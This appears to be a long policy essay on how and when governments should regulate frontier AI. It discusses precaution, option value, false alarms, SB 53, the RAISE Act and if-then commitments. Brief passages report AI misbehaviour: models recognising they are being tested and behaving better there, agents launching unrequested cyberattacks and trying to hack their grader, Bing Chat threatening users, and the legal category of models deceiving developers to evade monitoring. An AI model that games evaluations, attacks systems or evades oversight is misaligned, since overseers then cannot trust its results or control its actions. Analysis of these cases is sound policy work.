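|---|---|---|
| Policies for handling more capable models | General | Experts disagree about which abilities call for which safeguards |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | General | The science is young and methods change quickly |
| Reporting information about models | Specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for |
| Security against theft | In between | Security experts know a lot, but some threats are new |
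| Channels for reporting flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws | Software companies already have good practices |
| Marking AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Existing technical standards could be adapted |
| Research on risks | General | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing misuse | General | The best safeguards will change |
| Checking training data | General | Nobody knows all the ways that data can cause harm |

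Most of these ratings are sensible, but the one for marking AI-generated material is doubtful. The paper says marks are still unreliable and best practices don't yet exist for some uses, such as AI agents. By its own test, the requirement should therefore be more general.

They recommend starting with a duty to keep risks acceptable, alongside specific rules where these are already possible. Regulators and independent experts should watch closely how developers comply, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments should also urgently hire and train people who can judge what the companies are doing. As good practices emerge, more of the duty should turn into specific rules. The duty and the rules would apply only to frontier developers.

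American nuclear regulators moved the other way. They began with detailed rules for power plants and shifted towards general duties from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But the first nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the American military had developed it, whereas AI regulators start with much less knowledge.

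### The assumptions in 2026

The plan depends on seven assumptions, and its authors accept that more rules might be better if some of them are wrong. The first is that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast. This is now less true of cyberattacks. By June 2026 the danger was concrete enough for American officials to restrict two named models, so governments could probably write some precise rules about testing for hacking ability. It is harder to see what a precise rule against losing control of an AI system would contain.

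Another assumption behind this view is that safety practices are immature, which is still true of testing. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. A company could then carry out a prescribed test exactly as required and learn little about whether its model was safe.

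Their assumption that developers are best placed to invent safety practices is mostly right, since developers have the models, the money and many of the best researchers. But outsiders have made important discoveries too. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to programming. They trained one of OpenAI's models through a service the company offers its customers. Outsiders may therefore need access to a company's model to make such discoveries, but not help from its safety staff.

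The evidence that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest has grown stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Even with the conditions OpenAI attached, which included disclosing the change publicly, this is the competitive pressure that Musk described to the governors in 2017. As the authors recognise, this evidence doesn't settle what kind of law to write, because a company that would stretch the meaning of a duty might also look for gaps in a rule.

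The plan's main difficulty is its assumption that regulators, despite lacking expertise and information, can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed rules. The record since 2024 is not encouraging. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and with it the federal reporting requirements that regulators were meant to fill in under the plan. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic without publishing a test, so outsiders can't tell how well it judged the models. Britain's AI Security Institute had a strong technical team by 2025, but it tested models by agreement with the companies and had no legal power to stop a release.

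The last assumption is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. There are more developers now. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American reasoning models of the time, and let anyone download it. Google or OpenAI can still cope, but a university or small business that adapts a downloaded model may not be able to. This is a good reason to keep the duty limited to frontier developers.

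### Who checks the companies

Coglianese and Crum describe a way to make a general duty more definite without telling engineers how to build a model. They compare general-purpose AI with a knife, which can cut vegetables, open parcels or kill someone. Nobody could write a rule for every use of a knife, but hospitals make staff count the surgical instruments so that none is left inside a patient. Hospitals can do this without telling surgeons how to cut.

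One proposal for AI, called *management-based regulation*, would require each developer to study how people might use its model and what could go wrong, and to write a plan for dealing with the risks. The developer would have to follow the plan, check the results, record what it changed and repeat the process. Government or independent auditors would inspect both the plan and what the company did, and could carry out an emergency audit if a dangerous defect was discovered.

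This largely meets Brooks's demand because it specifies who has to do what differently, although it leaves them to choose the safeguards. It also avoids a problem with rules that set a required result. A restaurant might use a model to take orders and then let it answer questions about allergies, where a mistake could kill a customer rather than just cause a nuisance. An accuracy target for taking orders would not cover that danger, but a duty to review new uses should lead the restaurant to catch it.

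However, a company can write an excellent plan and still do very little. Without outside checks, developers would decide what counts as acceptable risk, much as American employers helped decide what civil rights law required of them. Coglianese and Crum expect companies' efforts to slacken if regulators stop paying attention, so they want regulators to have enough money and skilled staff to prevent this. For a similar reason, much of the plan that Schuett and his colleagues propose concerns oversight.

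Their reply depends on the claim that judging a safety practice is easier than designing one, which is often true. A building inspector can reject a cracked wall without being able to design a house. But the inspector can see the wall, while most of the evidence about a frontier model comes from tests that the developer chose and ran. A regulator who can't repeat those tests has to take the developer's word. Regulators therefore need access to the models as well as people who know how to test them.

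Specific reporting rules are therefore a sensible place for a legislature to start, because governments already know roughly what to ask for and regulators need the answers before they can judge anything else. If a legislature passed the broad duty and left the regulator's staff and access for later, it would be relying on developers to decide whether they had complied.

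## The view that warning and action must come before the harm

Passing a law to create a regulator takes time, and so does hiring its staff and getting them access to models. Musk's argument in Providence starts from delays like these. They are tolerable if a government can repair the damage afterwards, but he thought AI might do damage that nobody could repair. People who share this view want governments to act on warnings and accept that some warnings will turn out to be wrong.

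### Why waiting might cost more

How a company releases its model sometimes determines whether people can undo a harm. Anthropic could switch off its two restricted models in June 2026 because customers used them over the internet. It could not have done so if it had published the models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. People would have made copies, and a government that discovered a dangerous flaw a month later could have done little more than warn them. The case for acting before release is therefore much stronger for models that people can download.

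Laws also take a long time to produce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, that Congress can take several years to act. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier, and that they now write most of the leading AI companies' software. Suppose Congress needs two years to pass a law, and an agency needs two more to hire people and write rules. Any rule that companies must obey in 2030 then needs political support in 2026, when the danger may still look remote.

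Meanwhile the industry grows, and more people come to depend on it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. Once pension funds own those shares, a regulator that delays a model will also cost ordinary savers money. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, though. Governments heavily regulate airlines and drug companies even though these industries are enormous, so growth makes regulation harder but not impossible.

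### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They found that people who expect to learn more later should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Waiting keeps a choice open, and economists call the value of keeping it open *option value*.

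For example, suppose a government must decide whether to dam a valley. The dam is worth 100. The wild valley may contain plants worth 180 or nothing, with equal probability, so on average it is worth 90 and the dam looks better. But botanists will know the answer in a year, and a year's delay would reduce the value of the dam only to 95. By waiting, the government can keep the valley if the plants are valuable and build the dam if they aren't. Waiting is worth 137.5 on average, so the government should wait.

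Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies made a similar argument in an open letter in July 2026. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes them as saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. In the quoted sentence, they ask only for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

However, irreversibility doesn't always favour regulation. If a rule makes a company close a research programme, the team may break up for good. Delay can also be irreversible for the people who needed the technology. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Arrow and Fisher's result therefore supports an early AI rule only if the rule is easier to undo than the harm. That is plausible for a three-month delay before a release, but much less so for a decades-long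 ban.

### How likely the harm has to be

In an invented example, an AI accident would do damage worth 1,000. A government can act now at a cost of 40 and prevent 80% of the damage, or it can wait until the harm starts to appear. Acting late costs only 20, and nothing if the harm never comes, but it prevents just 30% of the damage.

Let *p* be the probability of the harm. Early action costs 40 for certain, plus a chance *p* of the remaining damage of 200. Waiting costs nothing unless the harm appears, and then it costs 20 plus the remaining damage of 700. Early action is therefore cheaper on average when

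40 + 200*p* < 720*p*

which is true when *p* is greater than 40/520, or about 7.7%. At a probability of 10%, early action costs 60 on average and waiting costs 72. At 5%, early action costs 50 and waiting costs only 36.

The threshold rises in proportion to the cost of acting early. It also rises if late action works better than the government feared.

| Cost of early action | Threshold if late action prevents 30% | Threshold if late action prevents 60% |
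|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 40 | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 19.2% | 45.5% |
| 200 | 38.5% | 90.9% |

People who disagree about early action may therefore agree about how likely the harm is. One may think a rule would impose very little burden, while the other thinks engineers could fix most of the damage after the first accident.

At a probability of 7.7%, the harm does not happen in about 12 cases out of 13. So a government could follow this calculation perfectly and still look foolish most of the time, because it would usually be paying to prevent harms that weren't going to happen. A list of warnings about harms that never happened isn't enough to show that acting on those warnings was a mistake.

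A serious weakness of the calculation is that people can justify almost any rule by describing a large enough disaster. If the damage were 100,000 and nothing else changed, a probability of less than one in a thousand would justify early action. Musk's argument about civilisation relies on the same reasoning. Opponents of a rule can also describe a disaster, such as a hostile dictatorship getting the most powerful AI first.

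### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers call the idea of acting before the evidence is complete the *precautionary principle*. It has a weak form and a strong one. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this version, a government can still decide that a measure costs too much.

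The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on in Wisconsin in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and for the people who want to carry out the activity to bear the burden of proof.

For AI, the weak form would let a legislature require tests for dangerous abilities before anyone had been hurt. The strong form would forbid a company to release a model until it had shown the model was safe. The threshold calculation supports only the weak form, because it still weighs a measure's drawbacks against the harm it prevents.

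### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes the timing problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act on limited evidence may choose useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait may act only after harm has occurred.

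AI poses a slightly worse problem than the dilemma Collingridge described. He expected people to understand a technology eventually, even if too late. But a company may replace an AI model before researchers finish studying it, so their evidence may be about a system that few people still use.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, go further and argue that waiting may not produce the evidence. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies may also avoid writing dangers down, because a plaintiff could use an engineer's worried email against them in court.

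The paper also warns that a good record can mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect the warnings they had.

Casper and his co-authors argue that industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation, citing tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unlabelled quotations about the need for evidence and invite readers to guess who said what. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of action on climate change, and members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024.

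The exercise is clever but slightly unfair. Someone who asked for more evidence before a government acted on a false alarm would have sounded the same, and been right. The paper's case is stronger when it examines who is asking for more evidence. It found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

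The paper separates *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process regulation*, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and his co-authors accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

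The paper lists 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of incidents. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each. Some companies fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. The paper replies that this would happen only if the information these rules produced persuaded lawmakers that stricter ones were needed, which is a good answer to anyone who says that policy should follow the evidence.

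Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom the paper quotes, raise a harder objection. They argue that estimates of the risk from AI as capable as humans are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. If they are right, nobody can say whether the probability is above or below 7.7%. But a government that waits is still betting that the probability is low or that late action will work.

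### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei joined the argument for slowing down on 12 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second is an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work.

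The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So he was asking for action after a small harm and before a large one. This was an easier request than Musk's in 2017 because people could investigate what had happened, although they still had to guess how much worse it might get.

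His plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety requirements and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. He says some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

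Amodei does not think earlier action is always better. He writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In terms of the invented example, acting in 2023 would have cost 40 and prevented almost nothing. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers would know how to use the time.

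He held a similar view of legislation. His June essay says that detailed laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026 he wanted the United States to regulate AI much as it regulates aircraft, with compulsory outside testing of the most capable models. The government would be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

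In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei has a large commercial interest in the slowdown he proposes. Anthropic sells the models whose development he wants to slow, and Karpf thinks it is currently ahead of its competitors. If every developer had to slow down, the leader would stay ahead. Amodei says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

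Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he isn't worried enough to delay selling shares. He also doubts that the outside evaluators would stay independent. If a company pays them well, they depend on its money, and if it pays them badly, they will apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on the energy company Enron. He points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines.

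This criticism of voluntary monitoring is convincing. Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei's June essay proposes letting the government keep a model off the market. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a better reason to distrust the details of his plan than to dismiss his warning, because other people can investigate the incident he describes. Governments should be especially careful about who chooses the evaluators and whether a company can send them away.

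### What a warning is for

Musk wanted people to learn about the danger before a disaster, and there is a practical reason for this. The costs of an AI rule fall on a few companies, which know they will be affected and can pay lobbyists. The benefits go to people who don't yet know that they would have been hurt, so they have no reason to write to a senator. After a disaster, people know about the danger, and politicians have support for a law that they could not have passed the week before. People who raise the alarm hope to create this support without a disaster.

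Warnings can also lead to better evidence. Casper and his co-authors quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who found that scientists went looking for damage to the ozone layer because somebody had predicted it.

But people judge warnings about future AI systems partly by the systems they can already see. Amodei writes that for years it was hard to convince most policymakers to do anything about AI, because it looked like the latest consumer app. He thinks the evidence became undeniable only when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how serious the risk to computer security was.

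Frightened people may also support whatever bill is ready, whether or not it is the right one, or demand a law that makes them less safe.

### The case against acting on fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known argument against strong precaution, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A government worried about nuclear accidents might close its reactors, but then power companies would burn more coal, and the smoke would kill people too. Strong precaution would forbid running the reactors, burning the coal and possibly going without the power. In Sunstein's view, people believe the principle tells them what to do only because they are looking at just one of the dangers.

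Sunstein objects much less to the weak form. He also supports special caution about catastrophes when nobody can estimate how likely they are. So his argument counts heavily against making every AI developer prove its model is harmless, but not against all early action. It also means the early cost of 40 in the invented example should include any deaths a rule causes, such as those of patients who wait longer for a cure.

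In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran explained how a society can become afraid of the wrong thing. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. When they hear others talk about a danger, they take this as evidence that it is real and start talking about it too. Those with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look ignorant or heartless. Each repetition makes the danger easier to remember. Campaigners can start this process deliberately.

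One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a chemical waste dump. It became a national scandal in 1978 and helped bring about a costly federal programme to clean up such sites. They thought the fear had gone far beyond the evidence. They wanted experts, somewhat protected from public pressure, to review and compare risks.

AI is a good candidate for this kind of cascade because almost everyone can picture a killer robot from a film, an image Musk used in Providence. But the same process can spread reassurance if worried engineers keep quiet because their colleagues laugh at doomsayers.

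### Japan's reactors

Regulation made out of fear can cause deaths. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, and within 14 months Japan had shut down all its reactors. Imported fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather.

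An earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held about 28% of Japan's population. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues compared this with the deaths from the accident. An estimated 1,232 people died because of the evacuation, and a projected 130 would eventually die from radiation. The researchers concluded that, across the country, higher prices had probably killed more people in four years than the accident would in total.

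The abstract of the 2021 version reports the deaths in cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident. That comparison was not quite the one Japan's government needed, because ministers could no longer prevent the accident. They had to weigh the deaths from expensive electricity against the deaths that running the reactors might cause in future, and nobody knows how many people the reactors would have killed.

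Fukushima is also an odd example of acting too early, because Japan shut its reactors after a disaster. The deaths are a strong reason to consider how a restriction will affect people who depend on the technology. They are at least as much a reason to be wary of making policy right after a focusing event, when fear is highest, as of making it beforehand.

### How common false alarms are

Critics of precaution have published long lists of supposed false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 of these cases and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the activity had not posed that risk. Four cases met both conditions.

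| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The 88 cases came from critics looking for the worst examples, not from a fair sample of all the times governments acted early, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which warnings turn out to be false. The study does show that the critics' lists are unreliable, because they counted acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms.

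The result also depends heavily on the 32 uncertain cases. If regulators had acted in all of them and every risk proved absent, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless, so a definition that requires high confidence will always leave many cases undecided. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for using questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. Some of the verdicts are debatable. The study counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe. It also counts Love Canal as a real risk, though Kuran and Sunstein saw it as a panic.

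Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also considered only government regulation, which matters for anyone who wants to raise public awareness, because a false warning can do harm without a law. No government restricted the MMR vaccine, so the scare about it doesn't count as a false alarm in their analysis, but many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. A false warning about AI could, for example, lead patients to refuse a useful medical system.

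The agency that published the chapter is not neutral either. In another chapter of the same volume, *More or less precaution?*, it blames opposition to the principle partly on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are rare partly because American agencies now make rules so slowly that they can seldom act quickly on an uncertain danger. If so, governments that acted faster on AI, as Amodei wants, might also make more mistakes.

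The swine flu vaccination programme is an example of such a mistake. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress gave him $135 million for the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme that December because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. By then about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and officials had reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

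One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. This would have kept the option of vaccinating open and spared the people whom the vaccine harmed. The head of the disease agency and a few others reportedly discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had reason to worry, because in the 1957 pandemic the flu had arrived earlier than expected and health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before it spread widely.

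## The view that evidence and preparation should come before restrictions

The adviser who suggested storing the swine flu vaccine wanted the government to get ready before it knew whether the danger was real. Some people want governments to approach AI the same way, acting now mainly to learn more and prepare, and restricting AI companies only once the evidence justifies it. They propose laws that produce evidence, promises to act if a stated danger appears, and stronger defences against people who misuse AI.

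### Making companies produce the evidence

After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, the Financial Times suggested that legislators rework its vague rules. Omaar (2024), in *California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, replied that clearer wording would not help because legislators didn't know how AI would cause harm. If Omaar is right, legislators had a reason to start with the process rules that Casper and his co-authors recommend. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) argues that the tools of AI governance should be at least as tentative as its goals. A reporting duty is more tentative than a ban because it is easier to repeal.

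Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended something close to this, without taking a position on any particular bill. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and that outsiders check what they publish. It also recommended legal protection for employees who report dangers and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

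They thought legislators could act before anyone was injured. For example, people could predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode. Their more useful example is ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming quite accurately while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The people who needed this evidence couldn't see it, though it had existed for decades.

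They also recommend looking at *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds beyond what people could already do. A chatbot adds very little risk if it only repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine, but much more if it can work out why a novice's experiment failed.

Some of the evidence has to come from people outside the AI companies. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe researchers who find a flaw in an AI system but have no legal protection and no proper way to report it. Many stay silent, or tell one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company.

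In November 2026, Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas proposed a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms. Knowledge at Wharton presents their case in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026). The title somewhat understates the importance of speed, since a government that measures harm well may still measure it too late.

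The limits of existing records show why someone might want such a system. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* sorts incidents from a public database into 13 kinds of harm and rates each incident's severity. But people report incidents to the database voluntarily, so a rise in the total may mean only that more people are reporting. Because each rating covers a single incident, the ratings also miss harms that build up slowly, such as job losses.

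A better system would need compulsory incident reports and figures on how much people use AI. Suppose incidents double from 100 to 200 while users quadruple from 100 million to 400 million. The number of incidents per user has halved, although someone who saw only the total would think harm had doubled. Even a perfect count would be much more useful for assessing the risk of fraud or bad medical advice than the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

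### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the California report's recommendations with "a very light-touch approach".

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Every frontier developer has to:

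- publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- let employees who work on safety report serious dangers without punishing them.

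A developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they test for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

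The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

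New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more ambitious. PYMNTS reported that it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replaced most of the act with a close copy of California's law.

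Hochul's complaint was much like Brooks's. The legislature could have answered it by asking a regulator to explain what counted as an unreasonable risk. Instead, the amendment removed the only duty that could have stopped a release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million.

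| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to write further rules | Narrow | Broad, held by a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement of ownership and contacts, and help pay for the office |
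| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |

New York's new office may prove to be the most important difference, because it can require companies to disclose more without a new law.

The civil penalties are small. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. In both states the penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

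The definitions could also leave out important developers. DeepSeek built R1 on a model whose training took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The revenue test is harder to defend, because a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model and avoid the heavier duties. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the California report warned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because they might miss important companies. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

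Near misses are a bigger gap, and they are some of the best evidence anyone can get before a disaster. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei hurt nobody, so its developer would probably have had to report it only if the agents' attempt to hack their grading system counted as this kind of deception.

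### The federal threat to the state laws

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks both acts could be prime targets. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need a court or Congress to agree. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

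In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main state requirements into federal law and then override the state laws. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had a separate draft bill. Neither had become law, and California's law remained in force. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warns that Congress could override the state laws years before federal officials had the tests and staff needed to replace them. Some definitions may take just as long. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

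### Whether disclosure stops anything

Under SB 53, a developer could tell California that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, describe its safeguards and release the model anyway. The law gives no official the power to stop the release. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) argues that this is why audits and assessments are not enough, and that companies act accountably when they face legal requirements and enforceable limits on risk.

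The history of tobacco supports this criticism. In the 1960s the United States made cigarette companies print a mild health warning on packets, but the companies went on disputing the science for decades. Bommasani and his co-authors use this case themselves, and conclude that "transparency alone is insufficient" unless someone independent verifies what companies say.

Verification is difficult to design well. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal a company would write its own framework and report, and decide what to redact. An auditor who checked whether the company had followed its framework might never learn what the report left out. Khan suggests that companies file a complete version with a regulator, whereas SB 53 only requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly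 designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

Disclosure still has some effect by itself. SB 53 lets the attorney general hold a company to its published framework. If a developer reports that outside evaluators had its model for only two days, customers and legislators considering a stricter law can ask why. But this takes time. If a danger could spread within days, somebody needs to have decided beforehand what would happen if the evidence was bad.

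### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to do this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under his version, a company would delay a dangerous model until the promised safeguards were ready. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The company would have to make sure users couldn't easily get this help. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

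The promise is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about when the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks such a model is thirty years away should expect the promise to impose almost no burden until then.

Anthropic has used a trigger of this kind. Its stricter ASL-3 safeguards applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. In February 2025 the company said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need these safeguards.

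Anthropic then tested that model, Claude Opus 4, partly by asking people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the line, though the result did not prove that it had. So when Anthropic released the model in May 2025, it added filters to block dangerous answers and made the weights harder to steal.

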